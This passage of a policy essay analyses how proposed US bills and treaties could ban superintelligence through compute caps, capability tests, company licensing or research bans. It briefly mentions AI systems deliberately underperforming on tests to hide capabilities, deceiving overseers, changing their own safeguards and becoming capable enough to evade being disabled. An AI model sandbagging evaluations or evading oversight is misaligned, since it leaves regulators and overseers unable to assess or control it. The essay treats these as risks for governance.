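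Both American bills are meant to apply earlier, covering AI that someone can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. A company could not then keep a superintelligent model legal by leaving out its memory or tools. But the law would also be harder to apply, because a company would have to work out whether any fairly simple change, including one nobody has thought of, could bring its product to the forbidden level. The changes that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's game score were easy once OpenAI's researchers knew which settings to change.

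Tests of ability can also give the wrong answer, either because of poor scaffolding or because the system deliberately performs badly. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of "scheming behavior" includes an AI that hides its true capabilities. Some abilities can't be tested directly. Letting an AI try to overthrow a government would be unsafe, so examiners would have to infer whether it could succeed from smaller tasks such as hacking or persuasion.

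The Sanders–Casar bill partly avoids this problem by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Examiners can test for these abilities in systems that are far from superintelligent.

But a ban on precursors can cover too much. A poker program deceives humans when it bluffs, and Astra arguably modified its own functions when it wrote tools for itself during ARC Prize's games. A narrower rule might cover only AI that deceives the people responsible for overseeing it, or that changes its own safeguards without permission. Narrower rules are easier to defend in court, though a system could be dangerous without breaking them.

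### Forbidding a company

Only people and companies can obey a law, so every ban must hold some of them liable. A ban that applies to developers could also cover dangers outside any model or system, such as the secret training methods that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan. The government could license companies to do advanced research, inspect them regularly and withdraw the licence if they broke the rules. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies would need authorisation to develop some advanced models and could lose it, and decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide.

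A company-based ban would work badly if it used the size thresholds in current laws and proposals. None of the three invented developers reaches SB 53's $500 million in revenue or the $1 billion in research spending in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. Developer A has too little of both, F has no revenue and spends $600 million a year, and E can build its system for much less than either figure.

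Size thresholds make sense for expensive duties such as yearly audits, but a clearly drafted ban costs almost nothing for a company that has no plans to build superintelligence, just as most companies don't need a compliance officer to obey the law against making nerve gas. So there is little reason to exempt anyone from a ban because of size, and the Sanders–Casar wording, "no person or entity", contains no such exemption.

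Licences and inspections would still need a threshold, since the government can't inspect everyone who owns a computer. Planned training compute would be a better threshold than revenue because it would cover A and F. E would need a separate rule, such as one for anyone who links several models into a system that can work for long periods without supervision.

Sanders and Casar want a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolving the company or closing it down. The technology could survive this, because staff could take what they know to another employer and someone could copy the weights. The bill therefore also targets the technology. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and could order dangerous systems disabled or disconnected from the internet. These powers would be most reliable before a system became capable enough to evade them.

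### Forbidding the work

A ban on developing superintelligence can apply at the earliest stage. The government could act when a developer announced its plans, while it was preparing to train a model, or while it was designing scaffolding. The ban would apply regardless of the developer's size or whether it planned to sell anything.

Deciding which work counts is difficult. F is an easy case if it openly says it is building superintelligence, but it could remove that statement from its website and continue the same work. E could say it was building an office assistant. A law that depended on a company's stated aim would mostly catch honest companies, so it would also have to cover work that a reasonable developer could foresee might lead to superintelligence. Experts disagree widely about which work might do so, and a jury would have to choose between their views.

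This matters for the criminal penalties because recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. If F's researchers had warned its directors that the next training run might produce superintelligence, and the directors went ahead, a prosecutor would have a good case. If E's engineers honestly believed that their twelve models were merely useful, a conviction would be much harder, even if they turned out to be wrong. Company records could therefore become important evidence, so some executives might prefer that staff not put such warnings in writing.

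A ban could instead name a particular activity. Casar says the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. This is more specific than "developing superintelligence", and many researchers think the process could lead to superintelligence quickly.

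The words "without human input" would be a weak point in a statute, because one employee who clicked "approve" each morning would supply some human input even if an AI designed the new model, wrote the training code and ran the experiments. But a ban on any use of AI in AI research would forbid a programmer to use a chatbot to fix a typing error. A workable rule might depend on whether people understand and choose the main changes to the new model. An inspector could partly check this by interviewing staff and reading logs.

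Research bans also raise objections that a compute cap largely avoids. A researcher can develop an important idea with only a laptop or a pencil, so a ban would be hard to enforce without monitoring a lot of ordinary scientific work. In the United States, a ban on publishing results would face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. Research bans could also hinder safety work, because the same experiment may show both how to control a model and how to make it more capable.

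### How each ban handles the cases

The table assumes a compute cap of 10^26 FLOP for each model, and the revenue and spending thresholds used earlier for companies.

| Ban attaches to | Company A's internal model N | Company E's linked models | Laboratory F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, through a compute cap | Stopped before training | Missed, unless the law adds up the models | Stopped before training |
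| System, through its abilities | Covered if the ban includes internal use, but only once N works | Covered once the system works | Covered once it has a working system |
| Company, through revenue or research spending | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Work, through its aim or foreseeable result | Covered from the planning stage, if the state can prove its case | Covered, but hardest to prove | Covered, most easily if F states its aim |

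A ban on the work itself covers all three cases, at least in principle, and it is the only option that does so before a superintelligent system exists, so it seems the best choice for the general prohibition. But it would be too vague to enforce on its own, and a compute cap sets a definite limit that A and F can't avoid by describing their projects differently.

E is the hardest case for any ban. Its system becomes dangerous when someone connects the parts, which may take a few engineers and no new training. A capability test would help if examiners could examine the system while it was still fairly weak, so the law would have to require E to test the system as it added models and tools. A smaller developer might never realise that it had this duty.

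Existing open-weight models raise a similar problem. If the weights of E's twelve models were public, thousands of people could try to connect them in new ways, and the government couldn't inspect every resulting system. A legislature seriously worried about such systems would need to consider limits on publishing some weights or on access to the computing power needed to run thousands of copies.

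### What inspectors can see

Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their concern about competition is reasonable, since a national ban doesn't stop work abroad. The Sanders–Casar bill would make such agreements American policy, but an agreement would need a rule that rival governments could check.

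Treaties have good reason to focus on training, because inspectors can count chips, measure a data centre's electricity use and examine records of large computing jobs. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a foreign model "exceeds human performance across most domains", and a government might refuse to let rivals test its best models. A treaty could therefore cap training compute even if the national laws implementing it also banned superintelligence by its abilities.

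Buildings are even easier to see. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. It also covers upgrades to existing ones, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214*, and its definition of an AI data centre includes sites above 20 megawatts with racks that use a great deal of power or advanced cooling systems. An inspector could check these features without seeing any company's code.

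But a moratorium on construction would let existing data centres keep running, and they could train N or E's models. It would also stop new data centres for harmless uses of AI, such as translation. Rules on how companies use large computing clusters, like SB 1047's customer checks, would be more precise but would require much closer monitoring.

### Ending the ban

Under the Future of Life Institute's statement, the prohibition could end once the public supported superintelligence and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe. Legislators would need a way to reach that point, and that way would also depend on what they forbid.

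A compute cap could rise in steps. For example, it might go from 10^26 to 2×10^26 FLOP after several years of tests on models just below the old cap, then stay there for another such period. A ban defined by superintelligence can't be relaxed in steps, because a system either meets the definition or doesn't. Its supporters would have to judge the safety of superintelligence from weaker systems, which may behave differently.

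A very broad research ban might never end, because scientists can't reach a consensus if the law forbids the experiments that would inform it. Legislators could permit approved safety research in secure laboratories, but those laboratories would hold some of the most dangerous models and would need strict inspection.
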